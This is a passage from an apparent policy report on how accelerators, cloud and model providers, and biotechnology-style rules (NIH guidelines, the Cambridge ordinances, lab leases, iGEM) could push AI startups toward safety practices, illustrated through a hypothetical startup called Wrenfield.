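Accelerators, like venture investors, may choose companies that would have done well anyway. To account for this, Hallen and colleagues compared 45 accepted startups with 217 near misses, which programme directors considered almost indistinguishable from those accepted. The researchers also adjusted for remaining differences in founders' education, experience and early web traffic. In three of the four cohorts, participants raised between 47% and 171% more money over the next two to three years. In all four, participants were 21 to 35 percentage points more likely to have survived or been bought.

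The fourth cohort showed no clear gain in funding, and its web traffic was 33% lower than it would otherwise have been. The same accelerator's cohort a year later did far better. With about 11 companies in each cohort, a few lucky or unlucky startups could account for some of this variation. Hallen and colleagues also found signs that accelerators picked better companies, so simply comparing graduates with other startups would exaggerate the benefit.

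Start-Up Chile lets researchers separate the effect of teaching from the effect of money. Each cohort had about 100 startups, and all of them received cash and desk space. About 20 also won places in an entrepreneurship school through a pitching competition. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared startups just above and just below the cut-offs for the programme and the school, reasoning that startups so close to a cut-off are nearly alike.

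"The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance: Evidence from Start-Up Chile" found no evidence that cash and desk space alone improved fundraising, growth or survival. For startups near the cut-off for admission to the programme's entrepreneurship school, adding the school roughly tripled the money raised, from $37,000 to $112,000 on average, and doubled staff from 0.9 to 1.8. Only 59 startups in the data attended the school, and co-author Michael Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board during the research.

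The school took fairly little of founders' time. They had a 30-minute meeting each month with staff, other founders and an industry expert, where they set goals and had to account for the previous ones. They also met important visitors, and the programme advertised them as its best companies. The study can't separate the effect of the meetings from that of the publicity and introductions. If the meetings produced the gains, an accelerator could add a safety goal to each meeting and expect some founders to achieve it. If the publicity and introductions did, the results provide little evidence about whether founders change their habits.

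Yu (2020), in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, found that accelerators also help founders decide to close their companies. About 900 companies from 13 accelerators closed earlier, more often and after raising less money than about 900 similar companies. Yu attributes this to accelerators giving founders clearer signals about whether their idea will work. This seems to contradict the higher survival rates in Hallen and colleagues' cohorts, but the two studies used different programmes and comparison groups, so they could both be right. A few leading accelerators may help companies survive, while a wider range of programmes mostly helps founders learn sooner whether their idea will work.

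None of these researchers measured safety. They show that a short programme can affect a company, but the changes they found were mostly ones founders already wanted, such as more money and staff. Wrenfield's founders would listen closely to a mentor who could help them raise a seed round, but perhaps less closely to one who wanted to discuss toxins.

### Startups that sell safety

Some accelerators and incubators help people found companies and nonprofits that work on AI safety, which is a different task from making ordinary AI startups safer. A company that makes tools for testing AI may be useful to Wrenfield, but Wrenfield may still not test anything.

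Seldon Lab runs a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco for startups in AI security and assurance. It offers each startup up to $500,000 and three months of in-person support, according to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. The first group together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. The accelerator announced six teams for its second demo day, in April 2026.

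Catalyze Impact ran a pilot programme in London in the winter of 2024–25. More than 200 people or teams applied and 11 organisations took part, according to its *Catalyze is hiring*. Participants said the programme had either made founding their organisation possible or saved them 11 months on average. At least seven of the 11 were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits. Catalyze helps founders find partners, mentors and funders, and its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* aims to give nonprofit teams around $50,000 to $300,000.

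BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lasts only five days. Pairs of potential co-founders work on a real problem in San Francisco, with all expenses paid, and can pitch for up to $200,000 in grants at the end. BlueDot says its 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from other funders.

These are the programmes' own figures, and money raised is a poor measure of how much they reduce risk. When a commenter on Seldon's funding page asked what difference the accelerator had made, its co-founder Esben Kran credited it with at least $565,000 of direct investment that the startups wouldn't otherwise have received, and with one company's successful funding round. He also said that Seldon had helped companies become public benefit corporations and write their safety mission into their legal documents, but had less effect on their strategy because the founders had strong opinions. General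 accelerators may find it even harder to change founders' plans, since Seldon is devoted to safety and works with founders who share that aim.

Companies that sell safety products or services also have to work safely themselves. One startup in Catalyze's pilot, which builds AI agents to speed up safety research, planned to share some of its tools only with vetted researchers because others could misuse them. This is an early example of deployment restraint, though the founder said secrecy would also protect the company from competitors. Seldon lists companies drifting away from safety-critical work as one of the main ways its programme could fail.

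Larger accelerators also support startups that sell safety products. Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Nvidia chose 35 startups for an eight-week programme in 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AWS, CrowdStrike & NVIDIA back 35 AI security startups* (2026). *Meet our Winter ’26 Accelerator Cohort* (Grife, 2026) introduces 16 companies at the accelerator Startmate, several of which build compliance tools or guardrails for AI agents. Programmes like these could make testing and security cheaper for other companies, though Wrenfield would still need a reason to buy the tools.

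### A minimum for three months

A general accelerator could ask every AI startup for the five things below. The list assumes that Wrenfield still has only its two founders, as it did when it joined its accelerator.

| Part | What the founders would do | What the accelerator could check by demo day | What would depend on later investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable person | Make one founder responsible for safety | Whether that founder can explain the latest test failures | Whether a later employee gets the time and authority to do the job |
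| Threat list | Write one page on how the software could cause serious harm | Whether a mentor who knows biology can find obvious gaps | Whether anyone updates it when the product changes |
| Access controls | Require login keys and restrict access to customers' credentials | Whether a login without a key fails | Whether staff who leave lose their access |
| Test set | Write 50 test requests based on the threat list, and run them before each release | Whether the software handles ten new requests correctly | Whether the company adds tests and pays for outside ones |
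| Stopping rule | Write down which failures block a release and who can overrule the block | Whether a deliberately planted failure blocks an update | Whether the rule holds when a large customer is waiting |

The work would take perhaps six days: one for the threat list, one for access controls, and the rest for writing the tests, connecting them to the release system and agreeing the rule. Two founders working five days a week for 12 weeks have 120 working days between them, so this is about 5% of their time. The lost time matters, but it is unlikely to ruin a company's chances on demo day. If they finished by the end of the second month, the accelerator would have a month of test records to review. Routines that start this early and run automatically are more likely to survive later staff changes.

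The stopping rule needs care in such a small company because the founder responsible for safety also wants to release the product. Wrenfield could let either founder stop a release, and require both to sign a short explanation if they release the product despite a failed test. Each explanation would take five minutes to write, and a later investor could ask to see them all.

The accelerator should do these checks itself instead of accepting a certificate. Inc. points out that Delve's clients may have unknowingly shown fraudulent credentials to their own customers, and a founder could do the same to investors on demo day. At half a day per company, one person could check a cohort of ten in a week. The largest cohorts that Hallen and colleagues describe had 125 companies, which would take the same person about 12 weeks, so a big programme would need to hire several checkers or concentrate on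 companies whose products could do serious harm.

Deciding what to do about a company that fails the checks is more awkward. The accelerator could keep Wrenfield out of demo day, but that would lower the value of its own 6% stake. It could instead take the milder step of telling investors at demo day which checks each company has passed. Founders would probably fix a missing login key overnight if the list would otherwise show that they hadn't passed that check. This depends on at least some investors reading the list, and many don't yet ask about AI safety.

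The accelerator could also help later investors take over enforcement. With the founders' permission, it could send the threat list and test records to the lead Series A investor, who could turn them into a covenant. The stopping rule most needs this second enforcer, because by demo day Wrenfield may have blocked only an update with a planted failure, not one that a paying customer wanted.

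## What cloud and model providers can see, require and refuse

Cloud and model providers bill startups every month and can stop service at any time, whereas an accelerator loses most of its influence over a startup at demo day. Providers also sell to most customers on standard terms, so one change to those terms could reach more startups than hundreds of separately negotiated investment contracts.

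A startup can rent chips by the hour, use free credits that cloud companies offer to attract young companies, or pay to send requests to another company's model. Wrenfield pays per use for a finished model, its accelerator could probably get it credits, and it rents chips when it adapts an open-weight model after the Series A.

| | Rented chips | Free credits | Paid access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
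| What the provider can see | Identity, payments, chips and hours used, power and network traffic | The application, then whatever the credits pay for | Requests and answers, unless another company hosts the model |
| What the terms usually demand | Lawful use, no attacks on others, a secure account | A young company, no resale, use before an expiry date | No banned uses, and sometimes proof of identity |
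| How the provider can enforce them | Limit the chips or suspend the account | Refuse or cancel the credits | Block a request, withhold a risky ability or close the account |

### What a cloud company knows about its customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers could take on four roles in regulating AI. As securers, they would protect buildings, machines and networks. As record keepers, they would record how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their claims, and as enforcers they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal is mainly meant to help governments supervise the largest AI developers, but a provider could also write safety conditions into its own terms of service and enforce them without a government.

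Keeping records is the easiest role, because providers already do it. A cloud company needs a customer's name, payment details and chip-hours to write an invoice, and it usually monitors power use and network traffic to keep its machines working. Providers can use these records to spot a very large training run, which in 2024 would have kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy with little traffic to the internet.

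The provider normally can't read a customer's code or data, so, as Heim and colleagues note, it can't check whether a customer ran a particular evaluation. When Wrenfield rents eight chips for a week to adapt its open-weight model, the cloud company can see how many chips it used and for how long, but not that the training weakened the model's refusals, or whether anyone tested them afterwards. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep a program's contents hidden while it runs, might eventually let Wrenfield prove, without revealing its data, that it had run a set of tests. This would still need development work, and it wouldn't show that the tests were any good.

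Providers' detection methods make errors. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified which of ten kinds of AI model a workload involved with 95% accuracy. Suppose a cloud company checked 10,000 workloads, of which ten were training runs it had to report. Software that was wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs, along with about 500 workloads that didn't need reporting, and somebody would then have to question 500 customers. The experiments also used fairly standardised workloads, so accuracy on real ones could be lower. A provider can avoid many of these false alarms by first looking only at customers who rent enough chips for a very large run.

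Cloud companies also act as securers for small customers. They lock their buildings, update their machines and separate customers from one another, usually to a standard that a ten-person company couldn't afford alone. Customers remain responsible for their own passwords, staff and access settings. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed group.

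Providers can easily close an account, but deciding when to do so is harder because they can see little of what a customer is doing. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's content. It enforced its terms only after journalists had told it what to look for, and journalists seldom investigate ten-person startups.

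### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Banks have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. Providers would verify the identity of any customer using more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the US government. The government could also require them to refuse some customers.

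Computing power is easier to control when it is rented than when the chips are sold. The seller of an exported chip can't take it back or decide how it is used, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access. Egan and Heim wanted a compute threshold high enough to avoid affecting ordinary developers, and expected the government to revise it as training methods became more efficient.

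The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a narrower version that January. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, say a report would include the expected computing power, the start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. They point out that a cloud company would have to ask customers for much of this, since it couldn't observe how they tested a model or whether anyone had broken in.

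Allison and Triolo thought in April 2024 that complaints were unlikely to stop the plan, but the Commerce Department doesn't seem to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, still listed the proposal as not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty, though the identity checks rested on an earlier order he signed in 2021.

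Some of the complaints would apply to any such scheme. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade body whose members are mostly small or medium-sized businesses, called the proposal too broad in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Identity checks would cost a small hosting company much more per customer than they would cost Amazon. ITIF, a technology think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule could divert staff from finding real attacks. It also doubted that the checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that got into networks through valid accounts.

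A different US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. US export controls had previously covered shipments of advanced chips but not renting them out remotely, a position the government stated in 2009 and repeated in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

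"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

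990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This threshold is based on the size of the cluster, regardless of how long anyone uses it, so it would cover 760 chips from the first hour. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is meant to keep computing power from foreign rivals. It would have little effect on an American startup that rents chips at home, and it does not address whether customers test their models.

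Suppliers can impose conditions of this kind without a law. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The report appeared twelve days before the rule took effect. Cloud companies with few other sources of advanced chips would find this hard to refuse. However, Nvidia had commercial and political reasons to care about export controls, and it has no comparable reason to ask about safety tests.

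Congress may also make it easier for cloud companies to report suspected misuse, though this would help only when they notice it. The Cloud Security Act, a bill two House members introduced in June 2026, would let companies voluntarily report it to the Department of Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### How far most startups are from a frontier threshold

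California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a rule for cloud companies could easily borrow that number. A billing department can check it roughly, because chip-hours convert into operations. Suppose a well-funded startup rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 10^24 operations

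This is a hundredth of the threshold. Rental prices vary by chip, contract and month. At $3 per chip-hour, the price used throughout the table, the run would cost about $2.2 million. The cost would be about $1.4 million at $2 and $2.9 million at $4.

| Training run | Chips and time | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrenfield adapts an open-weight model | 8 chips for a week | 2 × 10^21 | 0.002% | $4,000 |
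| A specialist biology model | 100 chips for 29 days | 10^23 | 0.1% | $208,000 |
| A startup's own general model | 1,000 chips for 30 days | 10^24 | 1% | $2.2 million |
| A model at the threshold | 10,000 chips for 289 days | 10^26 | 100% | $208 million |

The last cost exceeds the earlier $83 million estimate because these chips do only 40% as much useful work per hour for the same price. A startup could spend most of a $3 million seed round on one training run and still be a factor of 100 below the threshold at which anyone was required to ask questions.

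A lower threshold for particular subjects would cover more startups. The revoked 2023 executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Training at that scale would cost $208,000, which a company with a seed round could afford. But the provider can't tell from power use and invoices whether the data is biological, so it would depend on the customer's declaration.

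It is even harder to set a threshold that covers adapting an existing model. Wrenfield's $4,000 run is a fifty-thousandth of the frontier level, and thousands of companies probably do something similar every week. A threshold low enough to include Wrenfield would include nearly all of them, and most are doing nothing dangerous. The amount of computing power is a reasonable guide to which new models might have unprecedented abilities, but it is little help in telling whether a small company has removed a safeguard from an old one.

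Any threshold on total use also misses some of the computing that companies do on their own hardware or split among several providers. Heim and colleagues recommend common reporting standards across providers for this reason. For startups, however, the larger gap is that their use falls below the threshold.

### Login rules and free credits

Account security requirements have no such threshold. In 2024 and 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google each began requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key, for at least some logins to their clouds. Startups had to set this up or lose access to their accounts, but they didn't have to agree to a safety policy or have an accountant verify that they had one.

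This may be the clearest example of an outsider getting many small companies to adopt a safety practice. It was cheap for customers, software could check it, and the three biggest providers did it at about the same time, so a startup had little to gain by switching. It also suited the providers, who have to deal with the consequences when thieves run up a huge bill on a customer's account. A cloud company could extend this approach by blocking new accounts from creating public copies of stored data, or by warning when a former employee's login is still active.

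Cloud providers can ask more of startups when they give them credits. Because credits are a gift, a provider can attach conditions to them without renegotiating a contract or threatening to shut down a working product. Allison and Triolo note that many leading AI developers have relied on cloud credits to subsidise their research. Google's startup programme has advertised up to $350,000 of credits for AI startups, and in 2024 Amazon extended its credits to cover other companies' models, including Anthropic's and Mistral's.

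A cloud company offering Wrenfield $100,000 in credits could release $25,000 once every login required two-step verification, and the rest once the founders had written a threat list and a test set. The accelerator's minimum programme took about six days of work. Few founders would turn down $75,000 in credits for that much work, unless another cloud company offered $100,000 without conditions.

That alternative is the main difficulty. Cloud companies give credits away in the hope that startups will build on their systems and pay full price later. Each extra condition works against this aim, and several rivals want the same customers. Credits tend to expire within a year or two. By then Wrenfield's software may be hard to move, so the provider would keep some leverage, but using it would mean putting pressure on a paying customer.

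Checking is also a problem because, although software can detect whether a login needs a second step, a person has to read a test set to know whether it covers the right dangers. At half a day per company, checking 10,000 startups would take 5,000 working days, or about 23 people for a year. A large cloud company could afford that, but would have to be quite committed to do it. Accepting a check by an accelerator that already knew the company would be cheaper, though the provider would then depend on how careful the accelerator had been.

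### What a model provider can refuse

A startup's requests go through the model provider's servers, so the provider can notice dangerous use more easily than a cloud company watching power consumption. The provider can block a single answer or keep a record for review.

Model developers can't always review startups' requests. Many startups reach a model through a large cloud company instead of its developer. For instance, Amazon has told customers of its model-hosting service that the models' developers can't see their requests. The cloud company then has to do any monitoring. Some business customers also negotiate for the provider to keep no record of their requests, for good reasons such as patient confidentiality.

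Providers' use policies commonly ban help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the sexual abuse of children. A few providers' standard contracts also restrict how customers deploy their own products. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a qualified professional to review the model's output before it reached consumers in certain high-risk areas, including law, healthcare and finance. The list didn't include ordering chemicals, so Wrenfield could have switched off its human approval without breaking this term.

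Identity checks have also become more common. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its developer service. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for someone who has lost an account to return under a new name. The check links Wrenfield to a real person but doesn't identify the laboratories that buy Wrenfield's software, one of which would be the likelier source of a dangerous order.

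OpenAI's 2025 safety report on GPT-5 describes a partial answer. A developer can attach a code to each request that distinguishes end users without naming them. If OpenAI saw repeated attempts to get harmful biological information, it would recommend using these codes and might cut off a developer that refused. The codes could let OpenAI connect five innocent-looking requests from the same laboratory. OpenAI still wouldn't know whether Wrenfield had placed the orders, or whether the laboratory was real. Wrenfield is in a better position to find that out, much as suppliers of made-to-order DNA are with their customers.

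The same report announced a special access programme for life science research, in which vetted customers could apply for a version with fewer restrictions. Tiered access like this gives a startup a commercial reason to be careful. An ordinary safety filter might refuse some of the legitimate questions that Wrenfield's customers ask about toxins, and Wrenfield would lose sales as a result. If the provider offered Wrenfield the less restricted version on condition that it verified every laboratory and kept requiring a person to approve hazardous orders, those precautions would help it win business.

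This works only while the ability is scarce. If a rival sold an equally capable model without the filter, Wrenfield could buy that and avoid the conditions. The provider also has to keep checking after it grants access, because a startup has an incentive to behave better while applying than it does afterwards.

### When the provider holds back its own model

Startups that depend on another company's model also depend on that company's release schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI both talked about slowing down during 2026, and Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that this had unsettled some startups that build on their models.

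The pause Anthropic announced in November applied to a model it had not begun to train. Its current models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The 14-day wait covered by Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, applies before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones, so it doesn't directly take anything away from customers either.

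Anthropic's decision to delay general release until its misuse filters improve could matter sooner. Suppose Wrenfield has five months of cash left and has promised investors that automatic ordering will be reliable enough to sell once the next model arrives. A three-month delay would leave it two months to release the feature and raise money. It could keep selling what it has or switch to a rival's model. It could also release the feature on the current model and accept more mistakes, a new risk caused by the provider's caution.

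There seem to be no figures on how many startups switched suppliers. Competition affects the providers themselves. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra came out, even though its chief executive had just called for an industry-wide slowdown.

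Still, a provider that withholds a model can do what no investor can: restrain every customer at once, without asking any of them to adopt a policy or turn down a sale. But the restraint lasts only as long as the provider maintains it, and the startup doesn't form any safety habits from it. If the model came out in March with weak filters, Wrenfield would be no more careful than before.

### Privacy, rival suppliers and open weights

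More monitoring would let providers catch more misuse but would reduce customers' privacy. Wrenfield sends its provider unpublished research that belongs to other people. If a human reviewer reads every flagged request, a stranger might read a laboratory's best idea because it mentioned a toxin. Heim and colleagues suggest relying on billing and technical records where possible, and reserving closer inspection for very large users. That protects most small companies' privacy, but leaves providers without the information that would show whether a small company was doing something dangerous.

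A provider could ask startups what their software does and what safeguards it has when they open an account, instead of checking for itself. Wrenfield, for example, might declare that its software buys chemicals and that a person approves hazardous orders. The provider couldn't confirm this from its records, but a false declaration would give it a clear reason to close the account later. Writing the declaration might also prompt the founders to decide on a policy.

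Competition limits what a provider can demand, as it does for investors. A provider that asked Wrenfield for quarterly outside tests would probably lose it as a customer, though it could still require a second login step. The main providers would have to act together to impose more demanding conditions, but competitors who agree on terms that exclude customers may face problems under competition law. A legal duty on all providers would remove both problems, but it would set the details in a regulation that is slow to change.

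When Wrenfield uses an open-weight model, it has no model provider to answer to, and the cloud company that rents it chips knows little about what the model is doing. Wrenfield could avoid the cloud company too by buying the hardware for a few hundred thousand dollars, but most startups would rather rent because they don't want to run a server room. A cloud company's basic security rules would therefore still apply to many users of open-weight models, but its rules about what the model may do would be very hard to enforce.

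### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

The largest cloud companies own shares in some of the AI companies they supply. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity and, in some cases, rights to a share of revenue, consultation or some control. The AI developers had promised to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff were concerned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch, give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lacked, and affect rivals' access to chips and engineers. The report did not find that the partnerships were illegal.

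The commission was studying competition, but the same terms matter for safety. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 million in Wrenfield for a 5% stake and requires Wrenfield to spend $4 million of it on the cloud company's chips. The cloud company gets most of its money back as revenue. It can also ask for safety conditions as a shareholder and enforce them as a supplier, and Wrenfield can't easily switch suppliers. This gives the cloud company more power over Wrenfield than any previous outsider has had.

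It also has less reason to use that power. If Wrenfield spends $200,000 a month on chips, suspending it for a month would cost the cloud company $200,000 in sales. If customers then left and Wrenfield lost a fifth of its $100 million value, the cloud company's 5% stake would also lose $1 million in value. An independent supplier would lose only the sales. Alphabet has the same mixed incentives with Discovery Loop.

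Suppliers may also refuse service for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, a startup selling AI coding tools, said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the startup, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf found some capacity through other suppliers, but a smaller company might not have managed that in a week.

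This makes founders' suspicion of safety conditions more reasonable. A model provider that also sold software to laboratories could demand details of Wrenfield's customers in the name of safety, then use them to win those customers. It could also judge Wrenfield's tests inadequate just as it released its own product. A separate reviewer could look at customer records without passing them to the provider's sales staff. The provider could also publish its conditions, apply them to its own products, and give 30 days' notice before closing an account unless there was an immediate danger. Early on, 30 days would be long enough for Wrenfield to fix the problem or rewrite its software for another model.

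## Biotechnology's safety rules for grants, laboratories and DNA orders

Since the 1970s, biotechnology companies have had to satisfy funders, landlords, neighbours and suppliers that their work is safe, so their history shows what such conditions can achieve over time. But investors gave the blood-testing company Theranos hundreds of millions of dollars without finding out whether its machine worked.

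### Rules attached to research grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. This technique, recombinant DNA, could make bacteria produce a human protein such as insulin, but some biologists feared it could also create new germs. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched their risk.

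The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines. On 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) applied them with immediate effect to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and required some experiments to use weakened strains that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Each institution also needed a committee, now known as a biosafety committee, to review its experiments. Later versions required at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution, so scientists had to convince people who had much less to gain from the experiments.

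Universities complied because they could lose their grants. But the original guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to follow them too, but privately funded companies were still exempt. Congress considered extending the guidelines to companies but never did. NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily, and many said they would. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, said in 1981 that it would be happy to follow the guidelines, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen had a good reason to say this, because it was then asking the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for permission to open a laboratory.

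### Why young companies accepted Cambridge's rules

Cambridge is home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the summer of 1976, after a newspaper reported on Harvard's plans for a P3 laboratory, the city council suspended recombinant DNA work for three months. It asked a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to study the risks. The board recommended stricter rules than NIH's, and the council adopted them unanimously, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance, dated 7 February 1977 (City of Cambridge, 1977), banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees. The council's text also required each institution to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.

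The city's rules, which had no funding attached, lasted about a year. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that a 1978 ordinance repealed them by mistake, and that by the spring of 1979 the city's committee had lost so many members that its chair expected it to stop functioning. The repeal came to light in 1980 through a letter from Biogen, which wanted to move to the city. In the meantime, Harvard and MIT still had to follow NIH's guidelines because NIH was funding their research.

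Biogen then worked with the city to restore the rules and adapt them to manufacturing. Internal documents that Scheffler found show its reasons. Biogen's American advisers thought the laboratory had to be near Harvard or MIT. The company found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in Malden had raised concerns about its work. Cambridge was stricter, but it had already debated recombinant DNA, whereas another city might start that debate after Biogen had built its laboratory.

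In the negotiations, Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring for its staff, sterilisation of its waste before it reached the sewers, and oversight fees. But it objected to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then close a building that had cost millions of dollars. The two sides settled on one approval followed by annual inspections, and in April 1981 the council voted eight to one to extend the ordinance to companies. Founders negotiating a safety covenant with an investor may likewise accept a demanding test that they can read in advance more readily than a vague clause that lets the investor object at any time.

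The Genetics Institute, another startup, looked for a site in places without rules. In early 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville came to a meeting on its proposed laboratory, and the city seemed ready to ban the research. The company then tried Boston, where it faced another public fight, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

Banks gave companies another reason to comply. Venture investors wanted to pay for scientists, not buildings, so young companies needed construction loans, such as Biogen's for $4.5 million. Scheffler says in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that a banker making a construction loan is much more sensitive than a venture investor to permits and access to sewers. Lenders also worried that angry neighbours could stop a project halfway. For years afterwards, banks and landlords asked the city's committee for proof that a company had been through the approval process.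 That proof was probably more reliable than many of today's compliance certificates, because a company in Cambridge couldn't choose an easier inspector.

The city kept its leverage because growing companies had to come back for more permissions. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said the bacteria weren't dangerous, but it was negotiating for a plant that would grow bacteria in batches 100 times larger than the city's rules allowed. The company's president took water samples from the sewers and answered officials' questions. A seed investor usually can't get that kind of attention from a company two years after investing.

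California provides some counterevidence. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation. Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville and stayed after the city passed its own rules, hoping nobody would enforce them. Both companies became very successful. Cambridge could be strict because Harvard and MIT weren't going to move, and few suppliers or investors have anything as hard to replace. Scheffler's evidence also comes mainly from companies that settled around Boston, so it is weak evidence about those that looked at the rules and went elsewhere.

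Still, the rules have lasted far longer than most of AI companies' promises. By 2000, more than 40 recombinant DNA companies were working in Cambridge (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000, *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*). Scheffler counts 90 communities around Boston that had their own rules by 2024. The industry's trade body encouraged many of them to pass rules because it wanted predictable conditions for its members. Under the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), NIH's guidelines will stay in force in the city even if NIH abolishes them. It is unclear whether the rules prevented any harm, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared in 1975.

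### Conditions in a laboratory lease

A landlord can impose safety rules on a startup that has no grant. While the Genetics Institute was negotiating for space at a Boston hospital in 1981, neighbours objected, and the hospital promised to make the NIH guidelines a condition of the lease. The lease would have made the voluntary guidelines binding on one private company. The hospital could have enforced them more easily than most investors could, because a company that loses its laboratory has to stop work.

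The neighbours weren't satisfied and wanted the city to monitor the sewers and keep commercial laboratories out until they complied with a new ordinance. Their caution made sense, because the hospital and its tenant could have changed the lease at any time. The city eventually passed rules much like Cambridge's.

Shared laboratories today usually put similar conditions in their membership agreements. A two-person company rents a bench, and the operator provides safety training, waste collection and often a biosafety committee. The founders get these services far more cheaply than they could arrange them alone, so following the rules hardly feels like a concession. The operator can also see what is on the bench, so it can check compliance more easily than an investor who visits every two months.

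But a landlord's interests can conflict too. David Clem, who developed laboratories near MIT in the 1980s, took shares in some of his riskier tenants, much as cloud companies now do with AI startups. His tenant Repligen had promised in its business plan to have a working laboratory by 23 January 1986, and the city scheduled its final inspection for 21 January. Clem would have had good reason to let the company open on time, whereas the city's inspectors owned no shares in it.

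Wrenfield writes software and needs no laboratory, but many of its customers may rent benches in shared laboratories. Wrenfield could ask the laboratory's safety officer to approve a customer's orders for hazardous materials. The officer would know whether the customer exists and what it is working on, which Wrenfield can't easily tell from an online account.

### Safety rules in a student competition

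Some biologists learn these habits before they start a company. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), which grew out of a course at MIT in 2003, now attracts hundreds of student teams a year. Each team designs an organism with a new function, such as a bacterium that detects a pollutant.

Teams must describe the risks of their project and how they will manage them. They need permission before they use organisms or parts outside an approved list, and nothing they engineer may be released outside the laboratory. The organisers can disqualify a team that breaks the rules. This is a strong penalty for students who have spent a summer on a project, and imposing it requires almost nothing from the organisers.

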